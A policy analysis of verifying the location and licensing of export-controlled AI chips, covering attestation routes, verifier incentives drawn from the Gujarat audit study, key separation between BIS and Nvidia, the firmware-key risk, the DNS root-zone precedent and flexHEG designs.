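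*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to identify chips without the vendor's keys, by recognizing characteristics of their hardware. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. An independent laboratory could record these characteristics while the chips were new and recognize the chips later without Nvidia's help. However, the small tests do not show whether the method can tell 10,000 similar chips apart, and a hardware fingerprint does not show what firmware a chip is running.

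Commercial attestation does not yet withstand attacks by well-resourced owners with physical access to their chips, a weakness O'Gara and colleagues list among the open challenges. Whoever checks attestation will therefore need inspectors as well as servers.

### Two routes for the verdict

The verdict on chip 4,812 then has to reach BIS. RFC 9334, the internet's attestation architecture, describes two routes. In the "passport model", the owner gets the verdict from the verifier and presents it to BIS. In the "background-check model", the owner gives the chip's evidence to BIS, which sends it to a verifier.

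Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify their chips for BIS audits, appears to follow the first route. IAPS also had this kind of system in mind in 2024, when it wrote about owners making "verifiable claims" about where their chips are.

The passport route is better for the owner's privacy, because BIS learns that a chip passed but doesn't see its firmware, settings or reply times. But it also lets the owner choose what BIS sees. An owner with 10,000 chips could present 9,500 passes and say nothing about the other 500, or present a pass from early March after moving the chip in late March. If owners could choose their own inspectors, they could also order repeated inspections until one came back clean. If each inspector overlooks a breach one time in ten, an owner who ordered ten inspections would have a 65% chance of getting at least one clean report.

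BIS could prevent most of this by supplying the random number itself, which ties each verdict to one request, and by expecting exactly one verdict for every chip on the approved list.

On the background-check route, the owner sends evidence before anyone has judged it, so it can refuse to send any but cannot hide a failure. BIS, however, could withhold a pass, delay a disfavored provider's evidence, or try one verifier after another until one failed the chip. It would also collect raw records showing when a provider adds chips, updates them or suffers an outage, and competitors would pay to see those records.

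| Who withholds | Owner presents the verdict | Regulator sends the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bad verdicts, or chips it never had checked | Evidence, but not the verdict on evidence already sent |
| Verifier | A verdict, which leaves the owner with nothing to present | A verdict, though the regulator can send the same evidence elsewhere |
| Regulator | Its acceptance, though the owner holds a signed pass as proof | Evidence from the verifier, or the verdict from the owner |

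On either route, a verifier that sent each signed verdict to BIS and the owner at the same time would remove most of these opportunities. The verdict would only need to contain the chip's ID, the result and the reason for any failure, so BIS would not need the raw evidence unless the owner appealed.

The reply times need separate protection because they come from the landmarks, not the chip. An operator could discard a reply or change its recorded time before the verifier saw it.

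### CSET's study of location verification

*Tracking AI Chips* tries to answer several questions, including who should run the landmarks. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the study in September 2026. They judged methods of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

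In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers had compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS. Only physical inspections and what CSET calls ping-based location verification, which uses timed replies, met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

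The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, inspections and timed replies. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This strongly favors timed replies, although the result depends on the model's assumptions, and Feldgoise acknowledges that estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. CSET would still use inspectors to follow up on leads.

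CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from a Washington think tank, cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers. If each server cost $25,000 a year, which is only an assumption, the landmarks alone would cost between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that would be at most $12.50 per chip a year. IAPS's 2024 estimate was lower, at under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years.

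Staff to investigate failed checks could easily cost more than the servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes BIS as "sorely underfunded" and warns that it may struggle to act on the results without more staff.

CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict, and BIS would have one too if it ran the servers, because it would be keeping the evidence for its own accusations.

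CSET separately recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking that it is there, and reporting it if it is not, however many times the chip changes hands. The entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If responsibility passed along with the chip, it could end up with a shell company that had a strong incentive not to report the chip missing.

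If Nvidia becomes the responsible entity, these two recommendations would still let it delay reporting a bad measurement or attribute it to a network fault, although it could not alter the measurements on someone else's servers. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, would accept this discretion as part of company control. As a compromise, the third party could report every failure directly to BIS, along with a monthly count of passes for each fleet. BIS would then know about every missing chip without receiving a continuous record of the others.

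### The shortcomings that CSET stresses

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen warn that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays another outlet's summary, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell nearby data centers apart, and may be too coarse to tell countries apart near a border. Almost all of Singapore, for example, lies within 20 miles of Malaysia.

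Timed replies also cannot show who is using a chip, so they miss remote rentals. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checking users and uses as separate tasks, each with its own methods.

Attestation also doesn't cover every chip. R Street Institute, citing CSET, notes that some export-controlled chips lack the secure component that would sign the replies. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the older H100.

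CSET therefore values location checks mainly for generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. A licensing system that stopped a chip after one failed check would rely on them for much more than that.

CSET recommends signing the replies in firmware, because software is less secure and new hardware would not help with chips already sold. R Street Institute also objects that signing in firmware would open a network path into the part of the chip that protects customers' data. This security objection seems overstated, because the surrounding server can carry the messages, as it already does in confidential computing, though new firmware can always introduce bugs. R Street's warning that attackers could overload the landmarks is more convincing, and an overload would make compliant chips appear to be missing.

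Signing in firmware also limits the independence of CSET's third party. The third party would run the servers, but Nvidia would write and sign the code that responds to them.

CSET suggests that BIS should at first let each responsible entity use its preferred method, and then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. That is a reasonable way to develop a new technology. But if companies also chose and paid their own checkers, this would repeat an arrangement that worked very badly for pollution audits in India.

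### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative for two years, and described the test in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

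The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a treatment group and left the rest under the old system. In the treatment group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (chimney dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in that group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

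Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully in the treatment group. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the new incentives, not just from better auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the 80% cannot be credited to any one of them. A regulator that copied only the central pool, for example, could not count on the same result.

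The conflict of interest also applies to chips. A cloud provider that hires its own verifier can replace one that reports missing chips, so the verifier has a reason not to report them even if no one offers a bribe. The experiment also suggests that a regulator can change auditors' behavior by re-checking only a sample of their work.

However, repeating a check is less informative for chips. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a fresh reading from the same chimney, but a second chip verifier using the same certificates and expected values would repeat any error in them. A useful re-check needs a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of particular chips.

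The stakes are also higher for chips than for Gujarat's pollution audits. AI Frontiers cites a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price the provider's fleet would be worth about $375 million, so a smuggler could afford a bribe far larger than any audit fee. Gujarat also had dozens of auditors to assign, whereas perhaps only two or three organizations worldwide could verify chips. And someone who alters a verifier's software could falsify 10,000 reports at once, while a dishonest pollution auditor has to falsify them one at a time.

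Gujarat's auditors mostly erred in the plants' favor. A chip verifier that depended on BIS for its income might instead report too many violations. The experiment offers little evidence about how to prevent that.

### Appointing and paying the verifier

Neither the owner nor the vendor should appoint the verifier, because both may lose money when a chip fails attestation. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is free to customers. A neocloud therefore can't use the fee to influence the result, but Nvidia still pays for checks on its own customers.

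BIS could instead certify several verifiers and assign work to them at random. It should exclude any organization that sells chips, rents out computing power or consults for companies that do. Each verifier could serve a fixed term of perhaps five years, and BIS could dismiss it early only for listed reasons, such as failing too many re-checks. Otherwise BIS could remove a verifier for repeatedly clearing a provider that BIS disliked.

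The money could come from a levy on exported chips, paid into a central pool. If the landmarks cost $12.50 per chip each year, the provider would owe $125,000 a year, or about 0.03% of the value of its fleet. Even if inspectors and engineers made the system ten times as expensive, the charge would be about 0.3%. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to let an interested party pay for the checks.

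Congress could fund the checking with an annual appropriation, which would spare chip owners a levy, but it could cut that funding in any year. A levy would be steadier, but it would need a new law letting the agency keep the money, because federal agencies normally have to pass what they collect to the Treasury.

The pool should pay verifiers the same fee for a pass as for a failure, since paying more for either result would encourage false reports. It could pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, if inspectors re-checked failures as well as passes. If they re-checked only passes, a verifier could protect its bonus by failing every doubtful chip.

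### Rotation, re-checks and disagreement

If BIS gave each fleet a new verifier every year, a corrupt verifier could protect a smuggler for up to a year. Software allows much faster rotation. BIS could certify three verifiers and randomly assign each chip to one of them for every 30-day check. If a provider shipped 500 chips across the border and bribed one verifier, about 333 of them would still go to honest verifiers each month. The bribe would achieve little as long as the honest verifiers could detect that the chips had moved.

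All three verifiers would need to accept evidence in the same format. They would also share the landmarks, so a corrupt operator could deceive all of them. To guard against this, BIS could pay a second operator to repeat a small share of the timing checks from its own servers.

Inspectors would catch some cases that no server would detect, and they could expose a large diversion by checking only a few chips. If 500 of the provider's 10,000 chips were missing and an inspector chose 50 at random from the approved list, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be about 92%. If only ten were missing, the chance would be 5%, so an inspection of this size would usually miss a small diversion.

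The inspector should choose which chips to check and give the provider little or no notice. Rehman points out that the committee text of the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice.

Two verifiers checking the same chip will sometimes disagree. Requiring a pass from both would roughly double the number of honest owners' chips that are wrongly failed. If each verifier wrongly failed one chip in a thousand, about 20 of the provider's chips would fail every month instead of ten. Accepting a pass from either would let one corrupt verifier clear the whole fleet. It would be better to treat disagreement as a third result, with the issuer granting a short license, perhaps for seven days, while the verifiers compare the evidence and policy versions they used.

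Most disagreements should be easy to explain, because the same software with the same inputs gives the same answer. One verifier may have an old list of expected values, for example. If the inputs and the policy are identical and the verdicts still differ, at least one verifier is running faulty or altered software, and BIS should re-examine that verifier's recent verdicts. Disagreements over reply times are harder to settle, because nobody can recreate the network traffic at the time of the test. The second operator would have to repeat the test, and if the result was still unclear, BIS would have to send an inspector.

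## Letting the vendor run the system while the regulator signs the policy

Nvidia could probably start issuing licenses for AI chips sooner than anyone else, so an obvious compromise is to let it run the servers while BIS signs the policy they must follow. American courts have accepted similar arrangements with private operators, provided that the agency makes the decisions. The serious weakness is that Nvidia also signs the firmware that checks BIS's signature.

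### The keys, messages and logs

In this design, BIS writes the policy, approves fleets, and keeps its keys offline. Nvidia's servers check the chips and issue licenses with a key that works only for fleets BIS has approved. An outside, BIS-certified laboratory re-checks some of Nvidia's results.

| Key | Holder | What it signs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | BIS, offline | The list of other keys that chips should trust | One year |
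| Policy key | BIS, offline | The policy and decisions on appeals | The policy's end date |
| Batch key | BIS, offline | A fleet's chip IDs, and the issuing key that may license them | 90 days |
| Issuing key | Nvidia, online | Licenses | Listed chips only, 30 days each |
| Records key | Nvidia, online | Receipts, check results and logs | One year |
| Laboratory key | The laboratory | Re-check reports | Its term as verifier |
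| Identity key | Each chip | Attestations and license requests | The life of the chip |
| Certificate key | Nvidia | Certificates for identity keys | None |
| Firmware key | Nvidia | Firmware | None |

For chip 4,812, one of the cloud provider's 10,000, the messages would run as follows.

1. BIS publishes the signed policy and the yearly list of valid keys. Nvidia's servers load a policy only if its signature is valid.
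2. The provider sends BIS its chip IDs. BIS compares them with the export license and sends a signed fleet approval to the provider and Nvidia.
3. The chip signs a license request, which the provider forwards to Nvidia. Nvidia returns a signed receipt showing the time.
4. Nvidia's server sends a random number, the chip returns an attestation, and the landmarks time its replies.
5. The server applies the policy and signs the result, which names the policy version. A pass comes with a 30-day license and a failure with a specific reason.
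6. The chip's firmware confirms that the issuing key signed the license, that BIS approved that issuing key, and that the chip's own ID is on BIS's list.
7. Each night, Nvidia sends the day's log to the laboratory and a fingerprint of the log to BIS.
8. The laboratory picks chips to re-check, challenges them from its own servers, and sends a signed report to BIS, Nvidia and the provider.
9. If the provider appeals, BIS sends a signed decision to both companies. BIS can also send a signed suspension of the whole fleet.
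10. Nvidia releases firmware updates whenever it chooses, and nobody else signs them.

BIS logs its policies, fleet decisions and appeals. Nvidia logs requests, reply times, results and licenses. The laboratory logs which chips it picked and what it found, and the provider keeps its own requests and receipts. Each entry in Nvidia's log includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If an employee deleted a refusal from March 3, every later fingerprint would change, and the log would no longer match the fingerprints BIS already held.

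### Testing the design against the six abuses

Nvidia can't sign a new policy, but an employee could make its servers misapply the existing one, for example by using a limit of six milliseconds instead of the policy's eight. This has the same effect as a secret rule change. The laboratory could detect it by running the published policy on the reply times in Nvidia's log and comparing the results.

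*Selective denial* is harder to detect by sampling. Suppose Nvidia stalled 20 of the provider's renewals in one month because the provider had started buying a competitor's chips. If the laboratory checked a random 1% of the fleet's 10,000 renewals, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. The laboratory should examine every refusal and every late answer, and sample only the passes. If one check in a thousand fails by mistake, this fleet would produce about ten such cases a month. The provider should also be able to send its requests directly to the laboratory, in case Nvidia stops giving receipts.

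A license forged by a corrupt Nvidia employee would work only on chips that BIS has listed. The employee could still renew the licenses of 500 listed chips that the provider has shipped across the border, and write a false clean report for each. If the laboratory challenged 100 chips chosen at random, it would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 500, which could not answer from the right place. Copied identity keys would defeat those challenges, so the laboratory also needs inspectors.

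Nvidia has little reason to falsely accuse a customer, although a nervous compliance department might report every doubtful case to protect itself. BIS should wait for the laboratory's re-check before acting on an accusation.

The design does worst on *mass shutdown*. If Nvidia's servers stopped, the provider would lose 333 chips a day, and if BIS let the fleet approval lapse, all 10,000 would stop on the same day. Requiring both organizations to approve a chip before it can run makes it harder to run a chip improperly, but it also lets either one stop the chip alone.

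### If BIS or a third party ran the servers

In one variant, BIS takes over the servers and the issuing key, and does its own checking without an outside laboratory. In another, BIS certifies a third party to run the servers, and the laboratory still re-checks the results. The table shows who could commit each abuse alone, setting firmware aside for now.

| Abuse | Nvidia operates | BIS operates | Third party operates |
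|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule change | Nvidia, until a re-check | BIS | Third party, until a re-check |
| Selective denial | Nvidia by stalling; BIS by openly refusing a fleet | BIS, openly or by stalling | Third party by stalling; BIS by openly refusing a fleet |
| Forged license | Nvidia, for listed chips | BIS, for any chip | Third party, for listed chips |
| False clean report | Nvidia, until a re-check | BIS | Third party, until a re-check |
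| False accusation | Nvidia, until a re-check | BIS | Third party, until a re-check |
| Mass shutdown | Nvidia or BIS | BIS | Third party or BIS |

If BIS ran everything, Nvidia could no longer delay a disloyal customer, pass a valuable one that should fail, or stop a fleet by switching off Nvidia's servers. But BIS would write the policy, apply it and keep the only complete records. It could enforce an unpublished time limit, and a provider that suspected this could hardly prove it. This variant removes commercial favoritism but adds the risk of secret rule changes and false accusations that no outsider can check. Keeping the laboratory would restore much of the lost protection, so BIS should not run the servers without it.

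A third party that sells no chips would have no commercial reason to deny a license or issue a false clean report. But it could run out of money, which would create a new risk of mass shutdown. Nvidia would lose customers if its licensing servers failed, whereas a nonprofit funded by a government grant might lose very little. BIS could also pressure the third party by threatening to withdraw its certification.

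The third party is the best of these operators if its funding is secure. Nvidia is a reasonable operator to start with because its issuing key is easy to replace. BIS would name another organization's key in the next fleet approval, and Nvidia's key would stop working for that fleet within 90 days.

None of this changes who signs the firmware.

### How the firmware key can cancel the separation

The design depends on the chip confirming that BIS approved the issuing key. On a chip without dedicated circuits for this check, firmware does it. The firmware reads BIS's public key from memory, verifies the signatures on the fleet approval and the license, and lets the chip run if both are valid.

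Nvidia could release firmware that replaces BIS's public key, accepts an additional hidden key, or skips the test. The chip would accept any of these versions because its startup program checks only for the manufacturer's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that modified firmware could make existing chips depend on occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Even if the regulator signs those authorizations, the manufacturer can still remove the requirement.

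A forged license would then work even on an unlisted chip, and a chip could run without any license. Nvidia could also release firmware that rejected every license BIS had approved, which would stop any chip that installed it. An employee with access to the firmware key could sign such firmware without the company's leaders choosing to, as could a thief, and a government could compel Nvidia to sign it.

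Attestation would catch some altered firmware because its fingerprint would not be on the list of expected values, but a dishonest Nvidia employee could add the fingerprint to that list. BIS can prevent this with little effort by including the approved fingerprints in the signed policy, so that Nvidia cannot add one alone.

But this protects only chips that keep reporting. A smuggled chip with altered firmware doesn't need another license, so it never has to attest again. The laboratory would notice that the chip was missing, and BIS could punish the provider, but the chip would still be running in another country.

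Owners can sometimes get around the firmware's signature check without Nvidia's help. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement. An attacker would have to do this to each chip, while one leaked file with Nvidia's signature would work on every chip of that model.

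### Four remedies for the firmware problem

Requiring a second signature would prevent Nvidia from changing the firmware alone. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this, in which the chip computes the firmware's fingerprint and checks the attached signatures, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures from the *n* parties on its list. If Nvidia and the laboratory were the only two parties and both signatures were required, neither could install firmware without the other.

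The location of this program matters more than the number of signers. If the program is part of the replaceable firmware, Nvidia can sign new firmware that omits it, and the startup program will accept that firmware on Nvidia's signature alone. The startup program therefore has to count the signatures itself. Because the startup program sits in permanent memory, chips already sold cannot get this protection through an update.

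A second signer can also block a good update. If researchers find a serious flaw, customers will not want to wait while a laboratory reviews the patch. BIS would be an awkward choice as the second signer, because foreign buyers who already worry about American control would see a US agency approving the lowest-level code on their machines. The laboratory seems better, if it can review patches within a day or two.

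Fixing the issuer's public key in the circuitry would move the license check from firmware to hardware. In Petrie's embedded design, the manufacturer wires the key into each security block, and the block checks the license itself. Nvidia's firmware would only carry messages to and from the blocks. It could still stop a chip by failing to deliver a license, but it could not make the blocks accept an invalid one.

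Whether this arrangement helps BIS depends on whose key the manufacturer wires in. BIS gains nothing if it is Nvidia's issuing key. If it is BIS's root key, each block has to check a chain of signatures from BIS to Nvidia's issuing key to the license, which is more work than Petrie's simple blocks do. If the manufacturer wired in several of BIS's public keys and BIS kept some of the matching private keys in reserve, BIS could replace a stolen key a few times.

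New circuits also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia started now, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

**Published source code** would let anyone, not just one laboratory, look for a missing or altered check. Nvidia would have to make its build process repeatable, as it would for a laboratory's private review. Otherwise, it could publish code with the checks intact and ship different code. Unlike a second signature or keys fixed in the circuitry, this remedy could start with chips already in use.

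Nvidia would object to publishing all of its firmware, and publishing only the part that checks licenses might not be enough. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors for internal management, and some of them power a system processor with access to everything on the chip. Unpublished code running there could alter the published code after it loads. Petrie and Aarne prefer a separate, simpler processor whose whole design could be public without revealing trade secrets, but that again requires new hardware.

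Publishing the honest versions also cannot show that no secret version exists. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. Nvidia could keep its firmware key only in devices that count each use. If the devices recorded 14 signatures in a year and Nvidia had published 13 releases, an auditor would know to ask what the extra signature was for.

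**Inspection of sampled chips** tests whether the hardware matches its published design. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. One specimen would reveal a change made to every chip, but a change to only a few is much harder to catch. If 1% of chips had a hidden flaw, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. At $37,500 each, roughly the price of the smuggled chips that reached Russia, the sample would cost $11 million. If only 500 in a million chips had the flaw, inspectors would need about 6,000 for the same chance, at a cost of $225 million.

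Those odds are acceptable for circuits, because chips made from the same master pattern normally share any alteration to it. Firmware is different, because Nvidia could send an altered version to a single customer. Where inspectors can reach the memory that stores the firmware, they can copy it from the chip's board without destroying the chip, which lets them test much larger samples. They still cannot sample chips that smugglers have hidden.

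For chips already sold, BIS can therefore at best detect altered firmware. It should sign the list of approved fingerprints, have the laboratory rebuild each release from source, and copy the firmware from sampled chips. For new chips, BIS should require a second signature that the startup program checks and, once the design is ready, its own root keys in the circuitry. Until then, BIS has to rely on Nvidia's good faith to keep their roles separate.

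### The internet's root zone as a precedent

The internet has relied on a similar division since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file that lists where to find the servers for .com, .nl and every other ending. Signatures on the file let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, reject a forged answer.

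Verisign, an American company, maintains the zone and signs its contents with a zone signing key, which it changes every three months. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the key signing key, which certifies Verisign's key. Resolvers store the public half of ICANN's key and trust Verisign's key only because ICANN has signed it. ICANN's key thus does roughly what BIS's batch key would do, and Verisign's key resembles the issuing key.

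Verisign says it sends ICANN a file of the next quarter's public keys, in nine overlapping bundles, a month or two before each quarterly ceremony. At the ceremony, a computer displays the file's fingerprint as a list of ordinary words. A Verisign employee, after proving their identity and employment, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. If the lists match, ICANN signs the bundles with its key and returns them to Verisign, usually the next day.

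The devices that hold ICANN's key work only when three of seven "crypto officers" present their credentials. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven other volunteers. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, requires both groups to come from separate organizations unaffiliated with ICANN or Verisign in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The policy also forbids signatures valid for more than 21 days. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from the planning stage, would have gone further by giving several organizations a share of the key itself.

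Anyone can watch the ceremonies online and read the scripts and software. In 2026, IANA reported the key's sixteenth consecutive outside audit without an exception.

ICANN's signature certifies Verisign's key, but not what Verisign signs with it. Until 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, also had to authorize each change to the zone after ICANN processed it and before Verisign carried it out. NTIA called its role "largely clerical" because it only verified that ICANN had followed its procedures. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* found no record of NTIA rejecting a change that ICANN had decided on.

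NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) describes the end of this arrangement. ICANN and Verisign tested a parallel system for 90 days to check that they could produce the zone without NTIA. The government's contract with ICANN expired on October 1, 2016, and on October 20 NTIA released Verisign from its duty to seek approval. NTIA's power to refuse may have kept ICANN careful, or it may never have mattered, and an unbroken record of approvals is consistent with both. BIS would leave the same record if it signed every policy that Nvidia drafted, so it should also publish the drafts it rejects or changes.

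Replacing an operator may also be harder than the rules suggest. Under ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)*, a community process can require ICANN to move Verisign's work to another provider after three years. But Verisign has done the job since 1993, and CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* reports that the agreement was renewed for eight more years. This may only mean that Verisign does the job well. Still, BIS should have a second operator run a small part of the licensing system from the start, so that it has a working alternative to Nvidia.

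### The ceremonies of 2020 and the key change of 2026

After ten years without serious trouble, two of the root's ceremonies in a row went wrong. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a safe holding essential equipment would not open. Drilling out the lock took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defenses (Davies 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). The ceremony took place four days late.

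Then the pandemic kept the crypto officers from traveling to the April ceremony. ICANN's emergency plan allowed for a ceremony without them, but Davies, who runs IANA, says nobody had clearly defined when the plan applied. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who used them while the officers watched by video. ICANN signed nine months of keys instead of three so it would not need another ceremony before February 2021, and released them to Verisign three months at a time.

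Both decisions kept the internet running by weakening the separation. On a mailing list for DNS operators, Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, considered the period after the cameras were off, when staff would still hold everyone's keys. He trusted the staff but concluded that nobody could prove they had done nothing wrong. Olaf Kolkman, one of the crypto officers, told TechTarget that quarterly signing is meant to limit the damage to 90 days if someone steals a zone signing key. Signing further ahead gives up some of that protection.

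The planned change of ICANN's own key went better. ICANN generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, so that resolvers could add it to their trusted keys before it came into use. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the new one after about 500 days. ICANN began signing with it on schedule on October 11, 2026, and its *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, adds that ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing whether the change was responsible. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

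ICANN had earlier postponed its first key change from 2017 to 2018 because the signals from resolvers were confusing. Another attempt was delayed when it had to retire a key generated in 2023 because the devices protecting it had reached the end of their support. A designer who wires BIS's public key into chips should expect similar surprises but would be unable to send out a new key. Even if that were possible, 95% adoption would leave 500 of the provider's 10,000 chips unable to recognize a new license.

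ICANN's key ceremonies for the DNS root would suit Nvidia's firmware key better than its license-issuing key. A license server has to sign all day, but Nvidia could sign its few firmware releases a year in front of outside witnesses. Urgent patches would need a faster procedure, with the witnesses on call, because ICANN's policy only requires it to be able to hold a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice.

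### Where the comparison with the root zone fails

Verisign publishes the same root zone file for everyone, and nobody has to prove their location or good behavior to read it. Running the root therefore doesn't involve weighing evidence about users, reporting their violations or punishing them. As a result, the root's long record is encouraging about forged signatures and secret changes, but it provides no evidence about selective denial, false clean reports or false accusations against individual owners. NTIA could stick to clerical work partly because no user's business depended on how it interpreted a doubtful case.

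Outsiders can also check the root far more easily than they could check chip licenses. Anyone can download the root zone and notice a false entry, but publishing most of the records behind a chip's license would reveal details of a customer's business.

Resolvers partly share the firmware problem. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* notes that software vendors often deliver the root's public key through their regular updates, so a dishonest vendor could deliver a false one. But there are at least four independent resolver programs, so an operator who distrusts one can install another, while Nvidia's customers have no other source of firmware.

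The people who run resolvers also want the signature check to work, because it protects them and their users. If it fails, they can turn it off. Davies writes that one of the last resorts ICANN considered in 2020 was returning the whole root zone to its unsigned state. That would have made the internet less secure but kept it working. BIS has no comparable fallback, because firmware that let the provider's chips run without a license would do the same for every smuggled chip of that model.

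## Letting several states or an international body sign the policy

As long as BIS signs the policy, the cloud provider with 10,000 chips depends on a foreign government. The provider has few rights in American courts, and BIS could tighten a location rule to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. A rival power such as China would object much more strongly, and would hardly accept limits on AI training if an American agency alone signed the policy that set them.

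A policy signer above any one government would meet that objection, but the restraints on BIS would not apply to it. No legislature can take powers away from a group of states, and no court can make a powerful member obey. The founders would have to build most of the protections into the agreement and the chips.

### Where the key could go

In a *shared-key* design, several states each hold a key, and the chips accept a policy only if enough of those states have signed it. In a *single-body* design, states create an international organization that holds one policy key. Under *mutual verification*, the chips produce signed evidence about their work, but nobody can stop a chip. A state that finds a violation responds with measures such as sanctions or leaving the agreement.

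Suppose American intelligence suggests that the provider has lent 500 chips to a military laboratory. With shared keys, the United States would have to persuade other key holders before anyone could stop those chips. With a single body, the United States would file a complaint for the body's staff to investigate. Under mutual verification, the United States could demand evidence and cancel the provider's next shipment, but the 500 chips would keep running.

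### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could support any of these designs. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set the goal of chips that no state could use to break agreed rules on its own, with prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea into their sealed-enclosure design in April 2025. Aarne and Petrie's companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers the diplomacy.

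The central component is the guarantee processor, which sits beside the AI chip in the enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through it, so it can count the operations in a job, encrypt the results and sign a receipt. If someone cuts into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. That circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

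Receipts from many chips can support a claim without revealing the work behind it. Suppose a provider with 10,000 chips wants to show that no customer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model last month. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the fleet could have performed about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 30 days. The receipts have to account for all of that capacity, including idle time. If they cover only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> are unaccounted for. That is too few for a forbidden training run, but it might be enough if combined with a similar amount hidden by another provider.

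Rivals would have to trust the guarantee processor, so its design would be open for anyone to inspect. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, with experts from each side questioning every design choice. An open design does not prove that the factory followed it, so Aarne and Petrie also suggest stationing representatives of each major bloc in the factories, sending finished chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and closely examining about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

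The 2024 memo presented flexHEG as a way to avoid chip registries, location checks and human inspections. But Aarne and Petrie want a registry and random inspections, because early enclosures may not withstand an attacker who has unlimited time alone with them. The international body they describe would also set the design standard, monitor the factories and decide which chips the agreement covers, so it would be a large organization even if it never held a key.

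### Proving compliance or enforcing it

In the verification-only version of flexHEG, the guarantee processor signs evidence when the owner asks for it and never blocks a job. In the rule-enforcing version, the processor blocks forbidden jobs, such as a training run above a set size, and accepts new rules only after all or most of the participating states have signed them.
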